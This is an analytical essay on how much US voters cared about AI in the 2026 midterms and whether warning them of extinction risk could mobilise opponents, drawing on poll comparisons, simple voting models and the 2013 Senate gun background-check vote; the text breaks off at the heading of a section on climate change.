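# Do Voters Care About AI, and Does Warning Them of Extinction Risk Create Opponents?

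## The question, and how much AI counts with voters

Artificial intelligence (AI) became an issue in American election campaigns in the mid-2020s. Legislators in Congress and the states introduced bills to regulate AI developers, towns fought over the data centres that run AI, and campaigners warned of existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from the weeks before the congressional election of 3 November 2026, in which 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. A third saw a high risk that the growth of AI would end in human extinction.

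Pollsters also tend to find majorities in favour of restraining the industry. Blue Rose Research, Democratic analyst David Shor's firm, tested a statement that technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the American jobs it eliminates. According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, 55% supported it, nearly double the share who favoured letting companies profit as much as the free market allows.

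These numbers alone are not enough reason for a candidate to make AI the centre of a campaign. When The New York Times and Siena University asked likely voters in September 2026 which issue would matter most to their vote, only 11 of more than 1,500 named AI or data centres, according to *La influencia de la IA en las elecciones de Estados Unidos*, an article in the Uruguayan newspaper El País.

### Holding an opinion and voting on it

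*Salience* is how much weight an issue has in a person's attention and vote, as distinct from their opinion on it. A woman might tell a pollster that she wants strict safety tests for AI without having thought about the subject before or thinking about it again. Her opinion is clear, but the issue has almost no salience for her. She holds a *latent opinion*, a view she does not act on now but could if someone drew her attention to it. An *issue voter* is someone who would change their vote because of a candidate's position on one issue.

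Quite a lot has to be true before anyone becomes an issue voter on AI, and a simple model shows why. Suppose a voter compares candidates A and B. For each consideration $k$ (the economy, immigration, party loyalty, AI and so on), let $w_k$ be the weight she gives it and $d_k$ the amount by which A suits her better than B, with a negative number where B suits her better. She votes for A if

$$\sum_k w_k\,d_k > 0.$$

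Suppose a voter puts A ahead of B by 5 points, on an arbitrary scale, on everything except AI. She prefers B's AI policy, so $d_{\text{AI}} = -1$. If she gives AI a weight of 2, A's lead falls to 3 and she still votes for A. With a weight of 6, she would vote for B. But if A and B had promised the same AI law, $d_{\text{AI}}$ would be zero, and AI would not affect her vote at any weight.

So salience affects a vote only if the voter also sees a difference between the candidates, and on AI many voters in September 2026 did not. In the Times/Siena poll, 42% trusted Republicans more on AI and data centres and 40% trusted Democrats more. The other 18% had no view, compared with only 3% on immigration. El País takes this gap as another sign, subtler than the 11 people, that the issue had not sunk in. That may have changed quickly. After the next Times/Siena survey, in October, the director of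 Siena's research institute listed AI among the issues on which Democrats led by 8 to 20 points, according to Financial Express' *Democrats gain ground ahead of midterms*. The two surveys drew different samples, which is a reason for some caution about a swing of that size within five weeks.

### The worry about warning people

Legislators can do the same sum. If few voters will change their vote over AI, a legislator loses nothing by ignoring what most of them tell pollsters. That leaves the legislator free to follow lobbyists, or to follow personal judgement. (The freedom cuts both ways, since a legislator who privately fears AI can also vote for a strict law without paying for it at the polls.)

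People who want regulation therefore have a reason to end the indifference, usually through an *awareness campaign*, an organised effort to make the general public, not only officials or experts, notice a risk. The second half of the worry is that campaigners cannot control how people respond once they notice. A campaign that mobilises latent supporters of regulation may also mobilise opponents, and if the new opponents are more numerous, richer or angrier than the new supporters, regulation stands a worse chance than it did before the campaign.

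That could happen in at least three ways, which people often run together under the word "backfire".

*Opinion backlash* occurs when people who receive a message move away from the position it supports. For example, a man who mildly favours safety tests for AI might get a leaflet warning that AI could kill everyone. He finds it hysterical, decides that the whole cause belongs to cranks, and now opposes the tests.

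*Partisan sorting* occurs when supporters of each party adopt their party's position on an issue that did not divide them before. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both want the tests, but then Democratic leaders take up the cause, Republican leaders attack it, and each voter follows their own party. A campaign can do this damage even among people who never read its leaflets, by making the subject prominent enough for party leaders to want a position on it. President Donald Trump has already called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH, but his remark produces sorting only if his voters adopt his view.

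*Counter-mobilisation* occurs when opponents organise, raise money or lobby in response to a campaign or a proposed law. It can happen without any voter changing their mind. For example, if a state senator sponsors a bill to require the tests, the companies that would have to run them might hire lobbyists and pay for advertisements against the senator through a super PAC. A super PAC is an American political committee that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

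The distinction matters because each of these shows up in different evidence. A researcher can detect opinion backlash in an experiment by showing a warning to one random group and not to another, then comparing their answers. The same experiment would miss partisan sorting almost completely, because sorting takes months or years and depends on what politicians do in the meantime. Sorting would appear as a widening gap between Democrats and Republicans, possibly with no change in the national average. Counter-mobilisation may appear only in spending reports and lobbying records. Proof that warnings persuade the average reader therefore addresses opinion backlash, but not partisan sorting or counter-mobilisation.

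### From under 1% to over half

All of this assumes that voters are indifferent to AI, but how indifferent they look depends heavily on what pollsters ask. In November 2026, one could have quoted almost any figure from zero to 57% for the share of voters who care about AI.

The lowest figures come from questions that allow a single answer. Commentators most readily cite the Times/Siena poll, often without its date. Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026) places the interviews on 8–13 September, and TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) gives the sample as 1,503 likely voters. Eleven people out of 1,503 is 0.7%, and if the sample is treated as a simple random one, the true share probably lay between 0.4% and 1.3%. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, dates the figure to October in its review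 of the election, but the October survey was a separate one of 3,494 voters. Financial Express reports that respondents to the October survey most often named the economy (22%), inflation (11%) and immigration (10%) as the country's most important problem.

The month of the poll matters because the debate about AI was changing. During the phone interviews, AI researchers were publicly warning of an existential threat and industry executives were calling for slower development. The pollsters had finished the questionnaire before most of this happened, and it included no questions about AI safety. El País cautions that safety became a prominent political subject in the ten days after the questionnaire was finished.

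An even harder test is Gallup's monthly question to American adults, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup offers no list of answers and sorts the replies into categories afterward. The tables in Gallup (2026) have no category for AI. The nearest, "Advancement of computers/technology", drew less than half a percent of adults in every month from January to July 2026 except April, when it reached 1%. Respondents could give more than one answer, and the July total comes to 133%, so AI did badly even though people could name it alongside other problems.

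AI does only slightly better when respondents choose from a list. For Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), respondents picked the biggest and second biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16 that included AI. One percent put AI first, and 4% put it first or second. When Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) repeated the question a month later, the figures were 2% and 4%, while 45% put the cost of living first or second.

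Far more voters appear to care about AI when they rate each issue separately. Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote for Congress, and 44% called AI "very important" (more Democrats than Republicans did). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) presents a similar Gallup poll from October, in which the economy, healthcare and the Iran war came out on top. Gallup also had voters rate each issue, and the order comes from sorting those ratings, though the Cato Institute describes voters as having ranked AI and data centres 10th out of 11. Climate change came last, with 29% calling it "extremely important", and about 40% said the same of immigration, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. AI's share must therefore lie between 29% and about 40%, well above 1% even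 though it came second to last.

The highest figures come from the exit poll, for which interviewers questioned thousands of voters at polling places on election day and in the weeks before. More than half said AI data centres were a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In the state figures that the Cato Institute collected, 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi chose either "crucial" or "major".

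| Pollster and dates (2026) | Sample | What respondents did | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 1–19 July | 1,200 adults | Named the country's most important problem, with no list | Under 0.5% (computers and technology) |
| New York Times/Siena, 8–13 September, in El País | 1,503 likely voters | Gave the one issue most important to their vote | Under 1% (AI or data centres) |
| Echelon Insights, 11–14 June | 1,012 likely voters | Picked the two biggest issues from a list of 16 | 1% first, 4% first or second |
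| Saad, for Gallup, 1–19 October | 1,057 registered voters | Rated 11 issues one by one | 10th when sorted by rating (AI and data centres) |
| Pew Research Center, before the election | Registered voters | Rated 16 issues one by one | 44% "very important" |
| Exit poll, in CBS News, to 3 November | Thousands of voters | Said how large a factor it was in their vote | Over half, "major factor" (AI data centres) |

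### Why the answers differ so much

An open question requires respondents to think of AI unprompted, within a few seconds, on the telephone, and people care about plenty of things that don't come to mind that way. The phrase "problem facing this country today" also steers people toward present troubles, so a person who fears what AI may do in ten years could sensibly answer "inflation". Some concern about AI may also be counted under other answers in Gallup's table, since a worker who fears losing her job to software might say "jobs".

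Forgetting cannot be the main explanation, though. Everyone who took Echelon's survey saw AI on the list, yet only 1% chose it first in June, hardly more than in Gallup's survey the same month. The share is low because choosing AI means leaving out other issues, such as the cost of living.

On a rating scale, voters don't have to choose between issues. They can call everything very important, and many nearly do. The percentages in Pew's table add up to 823, so the average voter called just over eight of the 16 issues "very important". The bar was even lower in the exit poll, where about nine in ten voters said government corruption was a major factor in their vote, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). When the same poll asked voters to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. "Over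 half" is a low score compared with nine in ten, and the Cato Institute notes that AI came last among the issues listed in several of the exit polls that NBC published.

The percentages vary widely between polls, but AI's rank varies much less. AI comes 11th of 16 in Pew's ratings, 10th of 11 in Gallup's, and 29th of 39 in Blue Rose Research's. In Puck's July survey, it ties for tenth of 16 when first and second choices are combined. It is in the lower half of all four lists. A September poll by Emerson is an apparent exception. It placed AI regulation among the most important factors in people's votes, alongside the Iran war, jobs, tariffs, gas prices and immigration, according to NDTV's *US Midterms*. An issue's rank also depends on which other issues the pollster lists and how finely the pollster divides them, so one high ranking is weak evidence against four low ones.

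Another problem is that the Times/Siena, Gallup and exit-poll questions covered data centres as well as AI, so their figures count a voter who is angry about a building site and an electricity bill the same as one who is afraid of extinction. Echelon and Pew asked about AI alone. None of these pollsters measured the salience of existential risk, which must be lower than the salience of AI as a whole.

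### Which figure predicts votes

In the model above, a rating scale roughly measures $w_{\text{AI}}$, and a single-choice question shows whether $w_{\text{AI}}$ is a voter's largest weight. Neither measures $d_{\text{AI}}$, the difference the voter sees between the candidates, or how far her other considerations already favor one of them, so neither is, strictly speaking, a count of issue voters.

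The single-choice figure comes closer to measuring how many voters AI might move. Someone who puts AI above the economy might plausibly switch votes over it, while someone who rates it one of eight very important things will probably vote for their usual party. Exit polls have a further problem because the people they survey have already decided. A person who chose the Democrat for other reasons and then hears that the Democrat opposes data centres can truthfully say she agrees, and may call the issue a "major factor" even though it didn't affect her vote. If the 0.7% in the Times/Siena poll had all backed one candidate and then all switched to the other, the margin would have moved by about one and a half points, enough to decide only a close race.

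But the single-choice figure can also greatly understate how much an issue matters, as abortion in 2022 shows. The Center Square's *Economic issues are voters’ top priority, polling finds* compares two Gallup surveys from that autumn. In September, 4% of Americans named abortion as the most important problem facing the country. In October, 42% of voters rated it extremely important to their vote. The Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected a right to abortion, in June, and few people who followed the campaign would say that abortion mattered to only one voter in 25. An issue can rank second or third for many voters and still decide the votes of people who are otherwise undecided. The better signal that year was the rise in the share of voters who rated abortion extremely important, from 17% in 2002 to 27% in 2006 and 42% in 2022.

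In Gallup's monthly tables for 2026, "Guns/Gun control" never reaches half a percent on the "most important problem" question, no higher than computers and technology. American politicians have nonetheless feared gun owners for decades. An issue can score near zero on this question and still frighten legislators, provided that the few people who care will base their votes on it and the legislators know who they are.

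To count issue voters on AI directly, a pollster would describe two candidates who differ on AI and on several other things, and see whether respondents desert their own party's candidate. Pew took a step toward this by asking whether voters like or dislike leaders who support data centres nearby, but people can dislike a leader without voting against them. The available figures suggest that about one voter in a hundred put AI first in 2026, while perhaps four in ten would have agreed, if asked, that it mattered a good deal to them. Opinion in this second group is latent, and this is the group an awareness campaign hopes to reach.

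### Believing in extinction and ranking it nowhere

One might expect voters who think AI will probably kill everyone to rank grocery prices lower among their concerns.

Voters do not seem to care much about AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Six percent of all respondents listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction from AI was likely but did not list AI as a top-two issue.

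If 27% of voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction and 25% think so without prioritising AI, then about 2% both expect extinction and prioritise AI. That is about 7% of those who expect extinction. The other 4% of voters who prioritise AI make up between 5% and 6% of those who don't expect extinction. Rounding could account for the whole gap between these two rates. On these figures, voters who think AI will probably cause human extinction are about as likely as other voters to rank AI among the top issues.

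Perhaps "likely" is easy to say in a survey, and many of the 27% were expressing a mood about technology. Or perhaps they meant it and see nothing a congressman could do. Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs prefer a third explanation, that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. Two poll results offer some support for this. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, most Americans called AI bad for society, but they split almost evenly, 50% to 49%, on whether it was good or bad for them personally. In The Argument's poll, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

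Whichever account is right, the result casts doubt on the simplest kind of awareness campaign, which tries to convince people that AI could kill them and expects that to change how they vote. Over a quarter of American voters already said they were convinced. Telling more people might raise that share without making AI more salient to voters.

### Is it rising?

Jain and Yank-Jacobs also think the situation could change quickly. Jain compares it to *Roe*. Polls had shown that ending *Roe* would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the court ended it. Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis to raise the salience of AI.

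Gallup's monthly tables show how an event can change the share of Americans who name an issue as the country's most important problem. In February 2026, less than half a percent named war in the Middle East. The war with Iran began that month, and the share rose to 5% in March and 8% in April, then fell each month to 3% in July, though the conflict was still unresolved. Immigration fell from 20% to 12% between February and July. AI has had no comparable rise, since its nearest category has been at the bottom of the table from January onward, and the single percentage point it received in April is well within the noise.

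Gizmodo reported that AI had risen in importance over the previous year by more than any of the other 38 issues Blue Rose Research tracks, and had overtaken guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion. This and Gallup's finding can both be true, because respondents rarely mention a subject spontaneously until it has become a leading concern. An issue can therefore climb a long way up a list of 39 before many people name it in answer to Gallup's open question. It is also easier to rise fastest from near the bottom, and AI had still only reached 29th place. On this evidence, AI was gaining on other second-rank issues up to the election but had not begun to compete with the cost of living.

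In spring 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to pick the three issues they expected to matter most to voters in November. Ninety-three percent chose inflation and the rising cost of living. Six percent chose AI and data centres, with hardly any difference between Democratic and Republican offices. Legislators act on what they believe about their voters, and the staff who brief them believed that AI would win or lose very few votes.

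## Gun control: a majority that does not vote on its opinion

American gun law is the usual example of a policy that most of the public supports but does not get. In December 2012 a gunman murdered twenty children and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Polls then found that about 90% of Americans favoured background checks on more gun buyers, and Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Pat Toomey, a Republican from Pennsylvania, wrote an amendment to require them. Licensed dealers already had to check every buyer. The amendment would have extended the checks to all internet and gun-show sales but exempted private sales in person, according to The Washington Times (2013).

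On 17 April 2013, the Senate voted 54 to 46 in favor of the amendment. It still failed, because Senate leaders had agreed that any gun provision would need 60 votes, as MPR News' *Gun control loses* (2013) explains. (Sixty is the number needed to end a filibuster, in which a minority blocks a bill by refusing to let debate finish.) The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, supported the amendment but switched to "no" at the last minute so that he could call it up again later, according to Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013). So 55 senators supported the amendment, and 41 Republicans and four Democrats opposed it.

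President Barack Obama asked afterwards how something could have 90% support and not happen. He answered that supporters outnumbered opponents, but that the opponents "make sure to stay focused on this one issue during election time". Hudak (2013), in *Defeat of Toomey-Manchin*, wrote that 45 senators feared interest groups that represented a tenth of the public. The senators had some reason to be afraid, because the National Rifle Association (NRA), the best-known gun-rights group, had threatened to defeat those who voted for the amendment, Crosswalk reported.

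The senators gave other reasons. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, said in his office's *Wicker Opposes Expanded Background Checks* (2013) that he had defended the right to bear arms throughout his career and that the amendment fell short of that standard. He may well have meant it. We can't tell from a single roll call whether a senator voted "no" because he feared gun owners or because he agreed with them.

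### What a legislator has to guess

In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold describes legislators as caring intensely about re-election, though not only about that. When they consider a bill, they first ask which vote would help their chances more. If they see no difference, they decide on other grounds, such as their own judgement.

The first question is hard because most voters have no view of most bills. According to Wikisum's *Arnold*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, the legislator must identify every group that might care, including those not paying attention now. She estimates which way each group would lean, how strongly, and how likely it is to form that preference. Then she weights each group by its size, with extra weight for her loyal supporters.

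Arnold's "potential preferences" are close to what the first section called latent opinion, and they explain why a legislator might ignore a poll. A poll records what people say when asked, but the legislator wants to know what voters will think in October of an election year, after her opponent has spent a month telling them about her vote.

According to the notes, potential preferences are more likely to matter when a policy's effect is large relative to what people are used to. A proposed petrol tax of ten cents a gallon caused an uproar for this reason. They are also more likely to matter when the effect comes soon, since people notice early effects and lose track of later ones, and when the people affected live near one another. The fourth factor is an *instigator*, someone articulate who complains in public and rouses those who had not noticed.

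The NRA was the instigator for gun owners, and it could rouse them without being accurate. It argued that the amendment would make criminals of law-abiding citizens who transferred guns privately, although the amendment exempted private sales in person. On the day of the vote, Manchin accused the NRA of making false claims. A senator deciding how to vote had to consider what gun owners would believe about the amendment, even if they might be wrong.

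The other half of Arnold's account is what he calls the *traceable link* between a policy and its effects. To punish a senator for a harm, a voter has to notice the harm, connect it with a law, and know that the senator voted for that law. If the amendment had passed, a man who agreed to buy a rifle online and then had to undergo a check would have known what had changed, and the NRA would have told him how his senators voted. But if the check had stopped another buyer who would have shot someone, the person saved would never have found out and would have had no reason to thank anyone. Senators who supported the amendment would therefore have been blamed for the burden on buyers and received little credit for preventing shootings.

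Party leaders who want to pass a risky law can try to break the link. They can hide a provision in an omnibus bill, a large package that legislators accept or reject as a whole, or attach a pay rise for themselves to an unrelated bill. But the Senate voted on Manchin and Toomey's amendment separately and recorded how each senator voted. The vote came four months after a massacre, with the victims' families in the building.

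Supporters of background checks had trouble knowing how a senator voted, though publicity of that kind ought to have exposed the opponents too. Before a later round of Senate elections, The Nation's *Voters Are Ready to Punish Pro-Gun Politicians. There’s Just One Problem* reported that wide majorities favoured background checks but that voters seemed deeply confused about where the candidates stood on guns.

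### Senators close to an election

If senators fear gun owners, they should fear them most just before an election. *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) uses this timing to distinguish fear of gun owners from agreement with them. It models "secondary" issues, which only a minority of voters care about intensely. In the model, a politician wants to keep her seat but also has her own policy preferences. Her term has two periods, with an election at the end of the second, and in each period she votes on gun control, the environment and reproductive rights.

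Two inequalities are enough to show the intuition, though the full model is richer. Take a senator who privately favours gun control. Let $b$ be the value to her of voting as she believes, and $n$ the number of voters who will desert her over it. Let $c_1$ be the cost to her of each deserter if she casts the vote early in her term, and $c_2$ the cost if she casts it late. Suppose $c_2 > c_1$, perhaps because voters remember recent votes better. She votes for gun control early in her term if $b > c_1 n$, and late in her term if $b > c_2 n$. She therefore changes sides during the term only when

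$$\frac{b}{c_2} < n < \frac{b}{c_1}.$$

A senator can follow her beliefs for the whole term if few voters would desert her over gun control. If a great many would, she votes with the gun owners from the start. She "flip-flops" during the term only when the number is somewhere in between. A senator who is retiring or has a safe seat doesn't need these voters' support, so she should vote the same way throughout.

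The Senate suits a test of this because senators serve six years and a third of them face election every two years, so on any given vote some are close to an election and others are not. Bouton and colleagues took their lists of relevant votes from campaign groups, such as Gun Owners of America and the League of Conservation Voters. They assumed that senators privately hold their party's usual position. This puts Democrats in conflict with an intense minority of gun-rights voters, and Republicans in conflict with an intense minority of environmental voters, who have no equally single-minded opponents. Abortion has committed minorities on both sides, so an approaching election should not change how either party's senators vote on it.

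| Issue | Individual votes by senators | Who should move near an election | Estimated change in the last two years of a term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 1,460 (1994–2012) | Democrats, towards gun rights | 7 to 8.5 points comparing senators; about 10 points comparing a senator with herself |
| Environment | 37,277 (1971–2012) | Republicans, towards regulation | 1.7 to 2.2 points comparing senators; 1.3 to 1.4 comparing a senator with herself |
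| Reproductive rights | 4,995 (1997–2012) | Neither party | No significant change |

On each issue, the senators who were predicted to shift moved in the predicted direction, and the others did not. Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, voted on 11 gun measures and took the pro-gun side once, in 2008. That was the only one of the 11 votes held in the last two years of a term.

The further checks matched the model's predictions. Democrats who were retiring did not become more pro-gun, and neither did those in the safest tenth of seats. Bouton and colleagues measured the gun-rights minority in each state by subscriptions to gun magazines. Democrats became more pro-gun where subscriptions were moderate, but not where they were very low or very high.

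The gun result is less certain than this pattern suggests. In the simplest comparison between senators, the estimate is 7.1 points with a standard error of 3.8, so a conventional 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 14.5. Comparing each senator with herself gives an interval that excludes zero but is wide, from 1.5 to 19 points. Few senators retire in any year, so the lack of a significant change among those who do is weak evidence that they did not change. The study is persuasive because senators' votes followed a different pattern on each of three issues, and a single explanation accounts for all three. A general drift towards the centre before elections, for instance, would have shown up on abortion as well.

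Bouton and colleagues don't think donations are the explanation, although donations also matter most before an election. Lobbying expenditure on guns was about 2% of what the finance and insurance industry or the health industry spent. They argue that the NRA's main asset was members who would vote only on guns.

On abortion, where both sides have committed voters, senators vote with their party for the whole term rather than compromise or avoid taking a side. A campaign that creates as many committed opponents as committed supporters may therefore leave legislators as free to follow their own views or their party's as they were before voters cared about the issue.

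### Feeling strongly and doing something

In *Attitude-action Connection and the Issue of Gun Control* (1981), the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported a national survey about a law requiring a police permit to buy a gun. Supporters of the law said they felt slightly more strongly than opponents did, contrary to what "single-minded" suggests. But opponents were much more likely to have written a letter about it or given money. The opponents who felt most strongly were the ones who acted, while strong feeling led to hardly any action among supporters.

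The two repeated the survey in 2011 and described it in *The Gun Control Paradox*, published in Contexts. This time 57% favoured the permit law and 43% opposed it. Supporters again said they felt more strongly, but opponents were more likely to say that a candidate's position on permits mattered to their vote for Congress. Thirteen percent of opponents had both written to an official and given money, against 3% of supporters. In a town of 1,000 adults split this way, about 56 opponents and 17 supporters would have done both. According to Washington Monthly, the gap in action between the two sides was wider than in the earlier survey.

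Schuman and Presser suspected that organisation helped explain the opponents' activism. Of the opponents who had both written and given money, 34% belonged to the NRA, compared with 4% of the other opponents. This implies that more than half of the NRA members among the opponents had done both, compared with about 9% of the non-members. Some of that gap must come from committed people joining the NRA, and some members may have counted their dues as a donation. The NRA also cannot be the whole explanation, because two-thirds of the opponents who had done both were not members.

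Still, a supporter of gun permits who felt strongly in 2011 had no equally effective group to tell her when and to whom to write. An awareness campaign that frightens people but gives them nothing to do could leave its supporters in the same position, with strong feelings that their legislators never hear about.

### The break-even point

If a campaign mobilizes opponents as well as supporters, how much that matters depends on how many people each side has left to mobilize.

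In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 70% favour a new safety rule and 30% oppose it. Among those in favour, 2% would change their vote over the rule, which is 1,400 people. Among those opposed, 10% would, which is 3,000 people. A candidate who supports the rule gains 1,400 votes and loses 3,000, for a net loss of 1,600, even though voters favour the rule by more than two to one.

More generally, let $N$ be the number of voters and $f$ the share in favour. Let $s$ be the share of supporters who vote on the issue and $o$ the share of opponents who do. The candidate's balance is

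$$B = N\,[\,f s - (1-f)\,o\,].$$

Now suppose a campaign raises $s$ by $\Delta s$ and $o$ by $\Delta o$ without changing anyone's opinion of the rule. The balance improves if $f\,\Delta s > (1-f)\,\Delta o$, or

$$\frac{\Delta o}{\Delta s} < \frac{f}{1-f} = \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 2.33.$$

One percentage point of the supporters is 700 people and one percentage point of the opponents is 300, so the campaign helps as long as it adds fewer than 2.33 points of issue voters among opponents for each point it adds among supporters. It can make opponents twice as likely as supporters to become issue voters and still help.

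A campaign that adds the same number of points on each side, however, must add four before the candidate breaks even, at 4,200 votes each way. If it adds fewer, the rule still loses the candidate more votes than it gains, but by a smaller margin.

The result is much more fragile if some supporters change their minds. Each person who switches moves from a group in which 2% vote on the issue to one in which 10% do. The next table shows what happens in the same district if switchers become typical members of their new side.

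| Effect of the campaign | Issue voters for the rule | Issue voters against | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 1,400 | 3,000 | −1,600 |
| Adds 2 points on each side | 2,800 | 3,600 | −800 |
| Adds 2 points among supporters, 5 among opponents | 2,800 | 4,500 | −1,700 |
| Adds 2 points on each side; 5,000 supporters switch | 2,600 | 4,200 | −1,600 |
| Adds 2 points on each side; 10,000 supporters switch | 2,400 | 4,800 | −2,400 |

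In the fourth row, one supporter in 14 has switched, which cancels the campaign's entire gain. A pollster would report only a slight dip in support, to 65% of voters, and most people would call the campaign a success because the number of voters who care about the rule has risen by more than half. In the last row, 60% of voters still support the rule, but the candidate is worse off than without the campaign.

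People do sometimes abandon gun control when it might actually be enacted. Massachusetts voters rejected a handgun ban in a 1976 referendum. Bordua (1984), in *Gun Control and Opinion Measurement*, used that defeat and several surveys to argue that once strict gun control became a priority for people, the gun lobby understood the public better than its opponents did. A handgun ban burdens gun owners far more than a background check does, so the defeat does not show that 90% support for checks was an illusion. Even for permits, however, the size of the majority varies between surveys. The General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, found 74% support in 2010, and Schuman and Presser found 57% a year later with similar but not identical wording. At 57%, the break-even ratio falls from 2.33 to about 1.33.

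Arnold's legislator would also consider how many opponents might become active before the election. Suppose only 2% of opponents (600 people) would base their vote on the rule today, so that backing it would gain her 1,400 votes and lose her 600. If she sees an even chance that an instigator will raise the figure to 10% before the election, she expects to lose 1,800 votes on average, more than the 1,400 she would gain. She therefore votes against the rule, although its active supporters outnumber its active opponents. The supporters could not have prevented this by staying quiet, because she already counts opponents whom nobody has roused yet.

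All these sums count every issue voter as someone the candidate could win or lose, but many gun-rights voters would never support a Democrat, whatever her position on guns. The relevant number is how many issue voters are otherwise open to either candidate, and none of the surveys above measured it.

### The Senate's rules and the electoral map

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that it has little to do with the vote in April 2013. The amendment had the support of a majority of senators, so under a simple majority rule it would have passed the Senate without anyone feeling more or less strongly about guns. An NRA-backed proposal on concealed-carry permits won 57 votes that day, three more than the background checks did, and it also failed, because the 60-vote rule made it harder for either side to change the law.

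Senate procedure explains why 55 supporters were not enough, but not why only 55% of senators supported an amendment that 90% of the public favored. The amendment would also have had to pass the Republican-majority House, where MPR News judged its chances to be even slimmer.

Geography might help explain why the Senate blocked expanded background checks on gun sales in 2013. Every state has two senators, so thinly populated rural states, where many people own guns, have far more weight in the Senate than their share of the population. PBS's *Senate Blocks Expanded Gun Sale Background Checks* (2013) attributed the defeat to Republicans "backed by rural-state Democrats". The four Democrats who opposed the amendment on its merits were Mark Begich of Alaska, Mark Pryor of Arkansas, Max Baucus of Montana and Heidi Heitkamp of North Dakota.

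But geography can't fully explain the vote. If 10% of Americans opposed the checks, opponents could have been a majority only in states that together held less than a fifth of the population. All but four Republican senators voted "no", including those from Texas, Florida, Ohio, Georgia and North Carolina, where about a quarter of Americans lived. So if the polls were roughly right, at least some of these senators voted against the views of most of their constituents.

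Bouton and colleagues' study helps here because its comparisons hold procedure and geography fixed. Some of them set two senators from the same state against each other in the same year, and others follow one senator through her term. A filibuster cannot make a Democrat more pro-gun in her fifth year than in her second, and neither can the population of Montana. Their data end in 2012, but the 2013 vote roughly fits the pattern. Begich, Pryor and Baucus held seats that were up for election in November 2014. Heitkamp had won hers only a few months earlier. (Baucus fits less well than he seems to, since he announced his retirement within a week of the vote.)

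However, the effect is probably too small for intensity to be the main cause. About 20 Democratic seats were up in 2014. If a nearby election makes Democratic senators ten percentage points more likely to vote pro-gun, the amendment lost about two votes because of the election timing and would otherwise have had 57. Most of the opposition came from Republicans, whose votes on guns did not change with the electoral calendar and who were about 42 points more likely than Democrats to vote pro-gun overall.

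The gun-rights minority probably won more than two votes, because the method detects only senators who change position during their terms. It misses a Democrat from a strongly pro-gun state who votes with gun owners for all six years because she has no choice, and a Republican who adopted the position long ago to get his party's nomination. Nobody knows how many of the 45 opponents belonged in those categories.

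### How often the majority gets its way

State legislatures offer another check on the procedural explanation. They lack the Senate's equal representation of large and small states, and most can pass an ordinary law by simple majority. If the Senate's structure and rules were the only obstacle, state laws should match what most people in the state want.

Policies often don't match majority opinion. Matsusaka (2025) summarises a group of studies, including a 2012 study of state policy by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, that compare specific policies with public opinion. The policy matches the majority's preference only about half the time. Matsusaka found a higher rate for individual legislators, who voted with the majority in their districts 66% of the time. The two figures come from different sets of issues, but we would expect policies to match less often than legislators' votes if bills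 also fail in committees, in second chambers and through vetoes. Neither figure is impressive, since a legislator voting at random would match the majority half the time.

Researchers call this match *congruence*, and distinguish it from *responsiveness*, meaning that a policy becomes more likely as support for it rises. Suppose 60% of people in one state and 80% in another want a law. Policy is responsive if the second state is more likely to pass it, but incongruent in both states if neither has passed it yet. *Gay Rights in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2009) found that combination in eight policies affecting gay people. States responded strongly to opinion, even after controls for interest groups and for the ideology of voters and politicians, and they responded more when the policy was more salient. Yet several policies with clear majority support had not become law. *Gay Rights in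 Congress* (Krimmel, Lax and Phillips, 2013) examined 23 roll-call votes between 1993 and 2010. Opinion in a member's state or district strongly predicted the member's vote, but Congress as a whole was slow to act on policies that most Americans supported.

The majority is generally more likely to get its way on salient issues. A later study, *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, found that the mismatch between opinion and state law on seven prominent questions of health and immigration policy had persisted but shrunk somewhat. States were more likely to move towards the majority when it was lopsided. Persano's student thesis, which covered 2018 to 2022, had mixed results. Abortion and gun control were among the issues on which state policy responded most to opinion, but several dull technical policies, such as renewable-energy mandates, matched the majority more often.

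Gun control seems to contradict the general finding, since it is far more prominent than a renewable-energy mandate and Congress still defied a 90% majority. The likely reason is that these studies measure how much attention an issue gets overall, while a legislator needs to know whether that attention comes from supporters or opponents. In the imaginary district, with 90% in favour, a campaign could raise the share of opponents who vote on the issue by up to nine points for each point it added among supporters without a net loss of votes. But if 1% of supporters and 9% of opponents already vote on the issue, the two sides cancel out at 900 votes each.

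## Climate change: how a shared concern became a party question

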